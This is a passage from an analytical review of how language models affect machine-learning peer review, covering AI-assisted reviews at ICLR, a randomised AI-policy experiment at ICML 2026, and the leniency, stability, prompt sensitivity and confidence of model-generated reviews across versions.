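Emi also found that average ratings at ICLR 2026 rose with the amount of AI involvement Pangram's EditLens detected in a review. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) puts the averages in Emi's chart at roughly 4.1 for fully human reviews and 4.4 for fully generated ones. Neighbouring levels on the 2026 form are two points apart, so a gap of 0.3 is equivalent to about one reviewer in seven choosing the next level up.

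This evidence is weaker than the ICLR 2024 and 2025 results. Emi compared averages over different papers, so some of the gap may come from which papers the AI-assisted reviewers were reviewing. How reviews are grouped also depends heavily on the detector. In a sample of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, *Sem-Detect* (2026), which introduces a competing detector, classed 5% of the reviews as AI-generated, while EditLens classed 24% that way.

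Emi concludes from the gap that reviewers are leaving the judgement to AI. If they used it only to express their own opinions, he argues, human and AI reviews would have the same average rating. But that would be true only if reviewers who use AI would otherwise give the same ratings, on average, as those who don't. If reviewers who are short of time use AI more and also avoid harsh ratings, the averages will differ even when no reviewer takes advice from a model.

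A blog post about the same reviews, *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, mentions earlier community analyses that found the opposite, with AI-generated reviews harsher than human ones. It gives no authors, figures or methods for these analyses, so readers can't check the claim. The post does describe one case, in which researchers withdrew a promising paper after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram had labelled 100% AI-generated.

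A case like this can occur even when AI-assisted reviews give higher scores on average. People are also more likely to hear about such cases because, as Plagiarism Today points out, authors have little reason to report an AI review that favours them. If the community analyses started from authors' complaints, they would have found harsh AI reviews even if most AI reviews were lenient.

### The randomised experiment at ICML 2026

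None of these studies controlled who used AI. Dudík and co-authors came closer at ICML 2026, where they worked with the organisers to randomly assign some papers and some reviewers to either a ban on language models (Policy A) or looser rules (Policy B).

Authors had agreed to either policy for 16,877 main-track papers. The organisers picked 1,686 of these papers (10%) at random and assigned them only reviewers under Policy A. The other 15,191 papers could have reviewers under either policy.

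The organisers also randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy, 1,008 to Policy A and 912 to Policy B. These reviewers had all accepted both policies and had been given only papers that allowed Policy B. Dudík and co-authors compared the two groups' reviews on the 940 papers that had at least one review from each group.

| Outcome | Papers with Policy A reviewers only | Papers open to both policies | Policy B minus Policy A reviewers, same paper |
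|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Average rating (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Average stated confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Average length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Quality as rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.007 |

Ratings, stated confidence and decisions were practically the same. The only consistent difference was length, with reviews about 7% longer in the comparison of papers and 5.5% longer in the comparison of reviewers. Area chairs rated the reviews of papers open to both policies slightly higher, but half of that advantage disappeared when Dudík and co-authors controlled for length. The comparison of reviewers showed no advantage in quality.

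### How many reviewers followed the rules

In ICML's survey, 91.5% of reviewers under Policy B said they had used a language model, compared with 22.5% under Policy A, which banned them. The 36.5% figure for Policy B covers several forbidden uses: 24.2% of its reviewers had brainstormed feedback or questions with a model, 16.2% had drafted an outline or parts of the review with it, and 14.8% had asked it about the paper's strengths or weaknesses. The policy didn't mention checking technical correctness, which 40.7% had used a model to do. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload or said the limits were unclear.

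The true rates are probably higher. The survey left out reviewers whom ICML had already caught, and reviewers with a Gold award for good reviewing made up 41% of respondents but only 25% of all reviewers. Weighting the answers to correct for the awards hardly changed the rates, but it can't correct for people who preferred not to answer or didn't tell the truth.

Results from Pangram's detector are consistent with this. Dudík and co-authors ran it on 500 reviews from each of the two randomised groups of reviewers. It labelled 48.2% of the reviews under Policy A as human-written, compared with 35.4% under Policy B. The ban therefore reduced AI use, but by this measure about half of the reviews written under it still contained AI text.

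### What assignment to a policy can show

Because reviewers were assigned to the policies at random, the two groups should have been alike in generosity, expertise and spare time. The experiment is therefore trustworthy evidence that choosing Policy B over Policy A would barely change a conference's ratings. Rule-breaking doesn't weaken this result, because a conference that adopted either policy would have rule-breakers too.

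What AI help itself does to a rating is a harder question. A reviewer who would use AI under either policy, or under neither, adds nothing to the difference between the groups. The difference comes only from reviewers whose behaviour the policy changed:

effect of the policy = share of reviews in which it changed AI use × average effect of AI use in those reviews

By Pangram's labels, the share was 64.6% minus 51.8%, or about 13%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in ratings runs from −0.067 to +0.071. If the policy affects ratings only through AI use, dividing both ends by 0.13 gives a range of roughly −0.5 to +0.5 points for the effect of AI use.

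That range is too wide to show whether AI help affects ratings. The ICLR gap of 0.25 points corresponds to about 0.14 points on ICML's shorter scale. If AI help had that effect at ICML, the two groups' ratings would have differed by about 0.02 points, far too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers used a model under Policy B and 22.5% did under Policy A. If so, the policy changed the behaviour of 69% of reviewers, the range shrinks to about −0.1 to +0.1, and an effect of 0.14 is unlikely. The survey's shares differ from Pangram's partly because the survey covered any use, including help with understanding a paper, while Pangram checks only the wording of the review. So the experiment is good evidence that consulting a model in some way doesn't raise ratings by as much as the ICLR gap, but much weaker evidence about reviews that a model worded.

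The comparison between the two policies is least informative about reviewers who have AI write the whole review. Policy B also forbade this, so the additional AI use it encouraged was probably mostly help with polishing and reading, and there is little reason to expect that to change a rating. ICML's hidden instructions, which catch reviewers who paste in a model's answer, flagged around 1.5% of the reviews under Policy A and 2.9% of those under Policy B. If only these reviewers give inflated ratings, the comparison would barely show the effect.

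The results on acceptance are more informative. Pangram labelled 58.8% of the sampled reviews as human-written for papers with only Policy A reviewers, and 37.0% for papers open to both policies. ICML papers had 3.8 reviews on average, so the second group had about 0.8 more AI-written reviews per paper. If each of these had raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 points, as Russo Latona and colleagues estimated for ICLR 2024, the second group's acceptance rate would have been about 2.6 points higher than the first's. It was 0.5 points lower, and the 95% confidence interval extends only to about 1.7 points higher. The prediction is rough because it rests on a sample of 800 reviews, but the comparison suggests that any effect on acceptance at ICML 2026 was smaller than the estimate for ICLR 2024.

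### The model's opinion or the reviewer's habits

If AI-assisted reviews at ICLR really are more lenient, the model's assessment may be influencing the rating. For example, a reviewer leaning towards a 3 might ask a chatbot about the paper, get a polite list of strengths and fixable problems, and settle on a 5. One ICML reviewer said they may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", and another no longer felt that the review was completely their own. The pattern across papers fits this explanation too. When GPT-4o sets the rating itself, its scores are also furthest above human reviewers' scores for weak papers.

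The other possibility is that people who use AI would rate papers differently even without it. Liang and colleagues found a link between AI text and last-minute reviews, which fits this explanation. Someone who has only skimmed a paper may avoid a very low rating, because they would have to defend it, and may hesitate to champion the paper. Their ratings would then cluster in the middle. Compared with careful reviewers, they would look generous to weak papers and about average or slightly strict with strong ones, which is the pattern Sharma and colleagues found.

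The ICLR data can't separate these explanations. The clearest test would compare the same person's ratings with and without AI, but ICLR's reviewers are anonymous, so outside researchers can't tell which reviews have the same author. Detector error could also contribute to the gap if enthusiastic human reviews look more like AI text. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because GPTZero and the word-frequency method work differently and analyses using each found higher ratings.

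ICML's comparison of papers offers some evidence against the second explanation. Only the papers open to both policies could get reviewers who had specifically asked for Policy B, as a third of all reviewers had. Reviewers under Policy B wrote roughly three in five of those papers' reviews. If they had rated papers even 0.1 points higher than other reviewers did, whether because of AI or their own habits, the two groups' average scores would have differed by about 0.06, and the experiment would probably have detected it. The people who wanted to use AI were therefore not noticeably more lenient at ICML.

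That doesn't rule out such a difference at ICLR. A preference for Policy B doesn't show that a reviewer used AI, and many reviewers under Policy A used it too. ICML's reviewers were also working in early 2026 with newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while the reviews for ICLR 2024 and 2025 date from the time of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If older models praised weak papers more readily, AI's effect on ratings may have faded by 2026.

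Together, the ICLR studies suggest that reviews written with AI help probably gave weak papers slightly higher scores than other reviews did, at least in 2024 and 2025, but they don't show that AI caused the difference. Based on the ICML experiment, limited help with reading and wording is unlikely to raise ratings by much. No study has measured how much reviewers change their ratings after asking a model for its verdict.

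Dudík and co-authors describe an experiment at NeurIPS 2026 in which volunteer reviewers work without AI, with a model they can use freely, or with a model and structured guidance. According to NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment*, the organisers log everything that reviewers ask the model and everything it answers, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing how the reviewers worked. Researchers can use the logs to check whether a reviewer asked for a judgement and what the model replied. But volunteers who know that the organisers are recording them may be more careful than reviewers who are rushing to meet the deadline.

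## Scores when a model writes the whole review

In reviews generated for studies, models released up to 2025 usually gave papers much higher scores than human reviewers did. Several of the newest models are stricter than humans, so leniency depends on the model and version.

A simple formula separates three things that studies often run together. When a model reviews a paper, its rating is roughly

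r = a + bq + e,

where q is how much better or worse the paper is than average, and e is random variation that changes if the model reviews the same paper again. The level, a, is the rating an average paper gets. The spread depends on b, which is close to zero under rating compression. Stability depends on how small e is.

A conference could correct ratings that are too high overall by subtracting a constant, and it could average out e by running the model several times. Neither step helps if b is near zero, because the ratings then carry almost no information about how the papers differ.

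### High ratings from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 480 human-written papers and 60 AI-assisted ones from ICLR 2025. They included the conference's guidelines in the prompt and did not ask the model to be lenient or harsh. They avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the real reviews.

GPT-4o rated the human-written papers 1.62 points higher than human reviewers did. Nearly all its ratings were between 6 and 7, regardless of the paper's quality. In a separate sample of accepted papers, the gap was 0.71 points. If about 31% of the first sample was accepted, as in the ICLR data overall, the gap for the papers that were not accepted was about 2 points. AI-assisted reviews, by contrast, show no leniency towards accepted papers. GPT-4o also gave higher ratings than humans at NeurIPS 2025 (by 0.38 points on a scale of 1 to 6) and ICML 2025 (by 0.76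 points on a scale of 1 to 5), where most of the public papers are accepted ones.

Two studies of ICLR 2026 papers found even larger gaps with newer models. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, used 50 randomly chosen submissions in the version the reviewers had seen. This matters because the faults that reviewers complained about may already be fixed in a revised version. Baumann and colleagues ran existing AI reviewing software on 60 papers.

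| Model | Papers | Model's average | Human average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 480 from ICLR 2025 | – | – | +1.62 |
| GPT-5 | 50 from ICLR 2026 | 6.8 | 4.3 | +2.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | the same 50 | 7.9 | 4.3 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | the same 50 | 7.9 | 4.3 | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60 from ICLR 2026 | 7.3 | 4.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude | the same 60 | 6.1 | 4.3 | +1.8 |

GPT-5.1 scored papers one and a half levels higher than the human reviewers did on the 2026 form, where levels are two points apart. That difference is enough to move a typical rating of "marginally below the threshold" to between "marginally above" and "accept".

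### A narrow spread is not always compression

In Fichtl and colleagues' sample, the standard deviation of ratings was 1.9 points for humans, 1.0 for GPT-5, 0.8 for Llama 4 and 0.7 for Qwen3. Much of the spread in human ratings comes from reviewers disagreeing about the same paper, so the smaller spreads do not by themselves show that the models compressed the scale.

Two reviewers' ratings of the same ICLR 2026 paper correlate at only 0.18, so differences between papers account for about 18% of the variance in human ratings, and the rest comes from who reviewed the paper. A model that gave every paper the average rating of a huge panel of human reviewers would produce ratings with a standard deviation of about 1.9 × √0.18, or 0.8 points. Compared with that, the spread of GPT-5's ratings isn't small.

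Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5 was far too generous but still put papers in a sensible order; its ratings correlated at 0.62 with the average human rating. Llama 4 and Qwen3 varied their ratings a little, but their correlations with the average human rating (−0.01 and 0.13) were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The narrow spread of GPT-4o's scores also seems real. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human rating for each paper and grouped the papers by that rating. GPT-4o's average score barely rose from the weakest group to the strongest. GPT-4o was therefore most lenient toward papers that the human reviewers wanted to reject.

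### GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 came close to human ratings

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez got different results using 300 ICLR 2026 papers, of which 100 were rejected, 100 were accepted as posters, and 100 were accepted as orals, the small group selected for talks. They matched the three groups by topic and removed the decision from each PDF.

| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
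| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave scores that did not differ significantly from human reviewers' scores on rejected papers or posters, but they rated orals lower than humans did. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave higher scores than humans in all three groups, including a score of 8 for 16 of the rejected papers. None of the models gave a 0 or a 10. Human reviewers rated orals significantly higher than posters, but none of the models did.

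Part of the apparent harshness towards orals comes from how ICLR selects them. It picks orals largely because reviewers rated them highly, and because reviewers are so inconsistent, some of those papers were lucky in who reviewed them. Any independent reviewer, human or machine, would on average rate them a little lower. Some rejected papers were unlucky, so an independent reviewer would on average rate those a little higher, yet GPT-5.4 and Claude did not appear lenient on them.

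The PDFs may also have raised the models' ratings. They included the decision, so some were probably versions revised to address the reviewers' criticisms. If so, the two models would have been somewhat stricter than humans on the papers as originally submitted.

The contrast between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 can't be put down to the model alone, because the two studies used different prompts, software and papers.

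### What one generated review does to a paper's average

If GPT-4o replaces a human as one of a paper's four reviewers and the other three ratings stay the same, the average rating rises by 1.62 / 4, or about 0.4 points. The gap between AI-assisted and human reviews is about 0.25 points, so replacing a human review with an AI-assisted one raises the average by about 0.06.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that the odds of acceptance rise about 28-fold per extra point of average rating. At that rate, a paper with a 30% chance of acceptance would go to about 62% with the GPT-4o review and to about 35% with the AI-assisted one. The 62% figure is an upper estimate for papers near the acceptance line, because GPT-4o inflated scores mostly for weak papers, which would rarely be accepted even with an extra 0.4 points. With the 0.71-point gap for accepted papers, the chance would rise from 30% to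 about 44%.

So a reviewer who copies GPT-4o's rating shifts the average roughly six times as much as a typical reviewer who writes with AI help. That difference is also a sign that most reviewers in 2024 and 2025 did not copy the model's rating, although some may have.

### Twenty models on the same papers

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much the choice of model matters. Guo had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review papers submitted to ICLR 2027. The reviews were generated between 8 and 15 November 2026, before the conference made any decisions, so no model's training data could have included the outcomes. Every model received the same paper text, the official review form and an instruction to be as strict as a typical reviewer. A rating of 3 or 4 on this form favours acceptance.

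| Reviewer | Share of the main sample rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Hydrogen | 8% each |
| Eight OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 | 0% to 29% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

The main sample has only 24 papers, so Guo repeated the key comparisons on randomly drawn submissions, under a plan registered in advance. On 183 papers, the share rated 3 or 4 fell from 62% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5. On 60 papers, it fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. Humans gave a 3 or 4 about 24% of the time across all of ICLR 2027's first-round reviews, so by that standard the older versions were far too generous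 and the newer ones too strict.

This level varies even within one version. Opus 4.6 favoured 82% of the main sample but only 28% of the decided ICLR 2026 papers that it did not claim to recognise. That fits its near-human ratings in the study by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez. The gap between the two Opus versions was also much smaller on ICLR 2026 papers, at 14 points, although that comparison covered only 21 papers. The models generally placed the newer submissions higher, and Opus 4.6 had such a low threshold for a 3 that a modest rise put most of them above it.

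The models still used a narrow range of the scale, giving a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews of the main sample, compared with 60 of 72 human reviews. Part of this is unavoidable on a form with four levels. Human ratings averaged about 2.1, so even a perfect forecast of each paper's average human rating, rounded to a whole number, would be a 2 for most papers.

But the models also gave low ratings when Guo tested them on papers that had won awards at major conferences in 2025 and 2026, leaving out any that a model recognised. GPT-6 Astra gave a 1 or a 2 to 18 of 20 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol to 16 of 20, Claude Opus 5.5 to 7 of 12, Claude Fable 5.2 to 5 of 10 and Gemini 4 Argon to 6 of 16. The two GPT models usually gave a 2 to strong and weak papers alike, so their ratings were still compressed, but around a low rating instead of a high one.

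Most evidence of leniency comes from models that their makers have since replaced. OpenAI has followed GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1. Anthropic released four more Opus versions within about seven months of Opus 4.6, and Google has moved from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4. The later models in Guo's test are the closest to what a reviewer could use at the end of 2026.

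### Why the newer versions are stricter

A newer version might find more faults or weigh the same faults more heavily. To distinguish these possibilities, Guo removed every score and recommendation from the reviews that two versions wrote. Each version then rated both sets of criticisms without seeing the papers.

On 79 papers, the share that the Opus models favoured fell by 51 points between version 4.6 and version 5.5. Guo splits this into three parts:

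−51 = −35 (criticisms) − 30 (verdict) + 14 (scorer).

The first part is the effect of replacing Opus 4.6's criticisms with Opus 5.5's while keeping the same scorer. Opus 5.5's criticisms lowered scores more, and a harsher tone does not fully explain the difference. After another model rewrote all the criticisms in neutral language, Opus 5.5's still contained a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6's, and still lowered papers' scores by 24 points.

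The −30 arises because Opus 4.6, the older model, gave much higher ratings than its criticisms justified. It favoured 65% of the papers in its own reviews, but only 28% when it rated its own criticisms without seeing the paper or the original score. The gap was far smaller for Opus 5.5, which favoured 14% in its own reviews and 7% from its criticisms alone. The +14 means that Opus 5.5 was the more lenient judge of a given set of criticisms when it couldn't see the paper, although it was the harsher judge when both models could see the paper.

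The criticisms accounted for 51 points of Gemini's 71-point drop. They explained almost none of the 25-point drop from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol unless the scorer also saw the paper.

### The order of papers survives better than the level

Guo also asked each model to estimate each paper's percentile among all ICLR 2027 submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.73, although the share of papers they favoured differed by 44 percentage points. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5, so the update reordered some papers, but it had a much larger effect on how favourably the model judged papers overall.

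Selecting each Opus version's top 30% of papers gives the same result for about 46 of 56 papers. Using the raw ratings gives the same result for 32, no more than expected by chance. A conference that set a fixed cut-off, such as flagging every paper the model rates below 3, would have flagged 4 of 22 papers in the main sample under Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 under Opus 5.5. The conference would have to reset the cut-off against human decisions every time the provider replaced the model.

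OpenAI's Luna was less consistent across versions than Opus. The percentiles from GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna correlated at only 0.10 on the main sample.

### Reviewing the same paper ten times

A model's rating of a paper can also change between runs without any update to the model. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested this in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (October 2026). According to Voss's *56.5% Score Drift* (2026), they had models review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each under identical conditions, which produced nearly 14,000 reviews. GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent, giving 56.5% of the papers the same rating all ten times. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%.

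The headline has the figure backwards: 56.5% is the share of papers whose rating did not drift. Ten identical ratings in a row is also a demanding test. Depending on the model, all ten ratings stayed within one point of each other for between 91.5% and 100% of the papers. Voss treats even a one-point change between two reviews of the same paper as a basic failure, but human reviewing is nowhere near that standard. With a standard deviation of 1.9 and a correlation of 0.18, two human ratings of the same ICLR 2026 paper differ by about two points on average. (That compares two people, though, and nobody has asked the same ICLR reviewers to rate a paper ten times.)

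Scores were similarly steady in Guo's reruns. When Guo repeated the main sample, one paper crossed the line between 2 and 3 for each of the two Opus versions, three for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and five for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Developers can make an AI reviewer's scores more stable by accepting a narrower spread. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) describes AIPR, an AI reviewer already in use, whose ratings cluster near the acceptance line and vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7. Georgantas defends this trade-off as deliberate, arguing that a steady estimate near a reference value is easier to act on than a wider but noisier one.

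That defence only works if enough spread is left. A program that rated every paper 6 would be perfectly stable and useless. The relevant quantity is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the papers:

reliability = (variance between papers) / (variance between papers + variance between runs).

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, their reliability is 80% when the standard deviation between papers is 1.4 points, but only 20% when it is 0.35. Reliability therefore can't be calculated from run-to-run variation alone.

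### More models make many of the same mistakes

Averaging several runs of one model removes random variation, but not the model's consistent misjudgement of a paper. Using different models should help if they misjudge different papers. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. Individual models agreed with human reviewers about as well as humans agreed with each other. But the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors, and a panel of all eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans.

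A standard formula shows why. If every pair of reviewers has errors that correlate at ρ, then n reviewers are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Eight reviewers with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 4.7 independent reviewers. If the correlation is 0.3, they are worth 2.6, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. These correlations are invented, but they show how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of a larger panel.

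Mueller tried six remedies, including a more varied choice of models and instructions against conforming. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. Baumann and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their smaller sample, where the two AI reviewers' ratings correlated at 0.49. A conference that replaced several of a paper's human reviewers with different models would get far fewer independent opinions than reviews.

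### Prompts, rubrics and wording

Researchers can raise or lower a model's scores with instructions, though not always in the direction they intend. In the standard prompt, Guo told the models that ICLR rejects most submissions and that they should neither inflate nor deflate scores. Removing that sentence raised the share of papers rated 3 or 4 by 8 to 21 points. When given a more exact instruction, to rate roughly the top 30% of submissions 3 or 4, Opus 5.5 stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6 rose from 82% to 92%. A model that sees one paper at a time has no direct way to tell whether that paper is in the top 30%. The two Opus versions stayed at least 43 points apart under every change Guo tried.

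Better instructions may correct the overall level of a model's scores without improving how it ranks papers. Guo cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which adding guidance for area chairs to the prompt cut the average distance from human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20, but raised the rank correlation with human scores only from 0.377 to 0.387. The guidance corrected a in the formula above, but left the model about as good at telling papers apart as before. A close match between average ratings is therefore weak evidence that a model reviews well.

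Detailed scoring rubrics do not reliably make models agree with human reviewers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez mention earlier research in which a conference's official guidelines brought models' evaluations closer to human ones, but rigid scoring by rubric could move them further away.

A paper's style also affects how models review it. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers in two styles, one more confident and one more cautious, with instructions to leave the scientific content alone. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed the versions. Their reviews consistently favored the confident version. Rewriting papers in a style typical of native or non-native English speakers had much smaller effects, which varied from model to model. Using different review prompts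 did not change the direction or significance of any of these effects.

The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions (such as "may" or "appears") per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones. Because the confident versions were much closer to the originals, the result may show a penalty for heavy hedging more than a reward for boldness. Slightly lower scores for the cautious versions would also have been somewhat reasonable, because hedging can weaken a claim and these versions scored lowest on an automatic check of whether the meaning had stayed the same.

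Admitting specific limitations does not seem to lower a paper's scores much. Guo deleted statements of limitations and negative results from 21 papers and compared the ratings with those of copies missing an equal amount of background text. With the statements deleted, percentiles from the GPT models and Opus 5.5 fell by a little over one point on average, which is within the margin of error.

Rewording alone can nevertheless raise a model's rating of a paper, by 0.45 points on average in a test by Baumann and colleagues.

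### Do models favour AI-written papers?

If models prefer text like their own, researchers who let AI write their papers would gain an unfair advantage when AI also reviews them. The first results from Sharma and colleagues seem to show such an advantage. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient than human ones towards all papers, but the gap was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers.

Most of that extra 0.38 comes from differences in paper quality. AI-assisted reviews are most lenient on weak papers, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak. They made up 6.2% of the lowest quality group and 2.2% of the highest. When Sharma and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper, the extra leniency fell to 0.10 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.058). It was not statistically significant within any group of papers of similar quality.

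The gap between GPT-4o's ratings and human reviewers' ratings was 0.63 points larger for AI-assisted papers than for human-written ones, though this difference disappeared among accepted papers. The difference does not by itself show that GPT-4o favoured AI-assisted papers. In the ICLR data, human reviewers rated those papers 0.97 points lower than human-written ones, so a model that gave every paper a 6.5 would have shown a difference of about 0.97. GPT-4o's difference was smaller, which suggests that it also rated AI-assisted papers lower, but by less than human reviewers did.

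In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-written ICLR papers and had two DeepSeek models write an entire paper on the same topic as each one. The machine-written papers contained no real experiments. The models predicted the results, and Li and colleagues capped each claimed improvement at the size of the one in the matching human paper. Simulated panels of reviewers then rated both sets.

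| Reviewing model | Human-written papers | AI-written papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | +0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | +0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | +0.14 |

All three models rated the AI-written papers higher. In direct pairings, GPT-5.5 rated the AI-written paper higher in 47% of cases and the human-written one higher in 19%. It favored the AI-written papers more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, even though DeepSeek models wrote them, so a bias towards a model's own family doesn't explain the result. A general bias towards polished AI prose might explain it, since rewording alone raises ratings.

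Higher ratings for AI-written papers are favouritism only if the papers don't deserve them. To check, Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the biggest lead and asked people with graduate training to choose the better paper without knowing who had written it. In 30 judgements, they chose the human paper 17 times and the AI-written one 10 times, with three ties, a margin that could easily arise by chance. The models were most likely to have made a mistake in these pairs, so the result is weak evidence about the other 85.

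There is no good evidence that models or AI-assisted reviewers give special treatment to papers that people wrote with some AI text, once the quality of the paper is taken into account. In a separate study, three models from the first half of 2026 rated wholly machine-written papers slightly higher than real ICLR submissions, even though the experiments in the machine-written papers had never taken place. The reviewing models saw only the text, which reported results as plausible as those in the human papers.

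## How confident the reviews say they are

If area chairs give more weight to reviewers who state high confidence, an inflated rating does more damage when the stated confidence is 5 than when it is 2.

Critics often call AI-written reviews overconfident, which can mean three things. The reviewer's confidence score may be higher than a human's. The prose may sound more assured, with few phrases like "I may have missed this". Or the confidence may be badly calibrated, so that the reviewer is wrong more often than their confidence suggests. Each of these can occur without the others. For example, a reviewer who hedges every sentence and gives a low confidence score could still be right nine times out of ten.

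### What the number on the form means

The form's five confidence levels mix expertise, care and certainty. In the wording that Sharma and colleagues reproduce, reviewers who enter a 2 or a 3 say they did not carefully check the mathematics, and those who enter a 5 say they did. Level 4 doesn't mention checking, so it is the highest confidence a reviewer can state without claiming to have checked anything.

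Human reviewers also tend to be surer about weak papers. When reviewing human-written papers at ICLR 2024 and 2025, their average confidence was 3.66 overall but 3.57 for accepted papers. This may be because one clear error can justify a rejection, while a reviewer who recommends acceptance has to worry about errors they missed.

The number's meaning is less clear when a model supplies it. A model has been trained on a great deal of related work, but "carefully checked" has no obvious meaning for a system that reads the paper once and writes an answer. The number could still express certainty, but that can mean two things. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) distinguishes the confidence a model writes down from the probabilities it assigns to words as it generates text. The written number reflects whatever the model learned in training to associate with the word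 "confidence".

They measured the word probabilities too, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token),

where a token is a word or part of a word. The median was 1.24 for reviews by gpt-oss-120b and 1.35 for reviews by Qwen3-Next-80B. At a typical step, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 1.2 to 1.4 equally likely tokens. So these models find the text of a review very predictable, but that says little about whether the verdict is right.

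### Submitted reviews: slightly less confident with AI help

At the first conferences after ChatGPT's release, Liang and colleagues found more AI text in reviews with low stated confidence. The table shows the estimated AI share of sentences, with 95% margins of error.

| Conference | Confidence 1 or 2 | Confidence 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 13.2% (±0.7) | 10.7% (±0.2) |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 10.3% (±0.8) | 8.9% (±0.2) |
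| CoRL 2023 | 7.8% (±4.8) | 6.5% (±0.7) |
| EMNLP 2023 | 17.6% (±1.8) | 16.6% (±0.5) |

The difference in confidence is clear at ICLR and NeurIPS, but at the other two conferences it is within the margin of error. Liang and colleagues suggest that reviewers may feel detached from text they didn't write and therefore less sure of it. It is at least as plausible that the low confidence comes first, since a reviewer who gets a paper outside their field may turn to a model for help.

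Most AI text still came from reviewers who said they were at least fairly confident. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, counted how often ICLR and NeurIPS reviewers chose each confidence level. Only 8% of the ICLR 2024 reviews they counted had a confidence of 1 or 2. If reviews are of similar length, this figure and the shares in the table imply that about 90% of the AI text was in reviews with a confidence of 3 or more.

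Sharma and colleagues found an equally small difference in the averages. On human-written papers at ICLR 2024 and 2025, the mean stated confidence was 3.66 in human reviews and 3.61 in AI-assisted ones. This is consistent with Liang and colleagues' shares, which imply that about 10% of AI text and 8% of human text came from reviewers with a confidence of 1 or 2. Those reviewers' average confidence was about 1.8 points below everyone else's, so the expected gap is about 0.04 points, close to the measured 0.05.

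The gap is larger between reviews of the same paper. On 10,540 human-written ICLR papers, confidence scores averaged 0.116 points lower in AI-assisted reviews than in human ones, as if about one reviewer in nine had chosen the next level down. At NeurIPS, AI-assisted reviews had slightly higher average confidence in both 2024 and 2025, but compared with human reviews of the same paper, their confidence was 0.08 points lower in 2024 and 0.06 points lower in 2025.

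The mix of topics could explain why simple averages hide part of the gap. Liang and colleagues estimated an AI share of 20.9% in ICLR 2024 reviews of papers on datasets and benchmarks, compared with 7.3% for learning theory and 5.8% for optimisation. If reviewers generally feel surer about benchmarks than about proofs, AI-assisted reviews will be more common on papers where confidence is high among all reviewers.

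As with ratings, none of this shows that AI help changes how confident a reviewer feels. In the randomised experiment at ICML 2026, stated confidence was practically the same under both AI policies.

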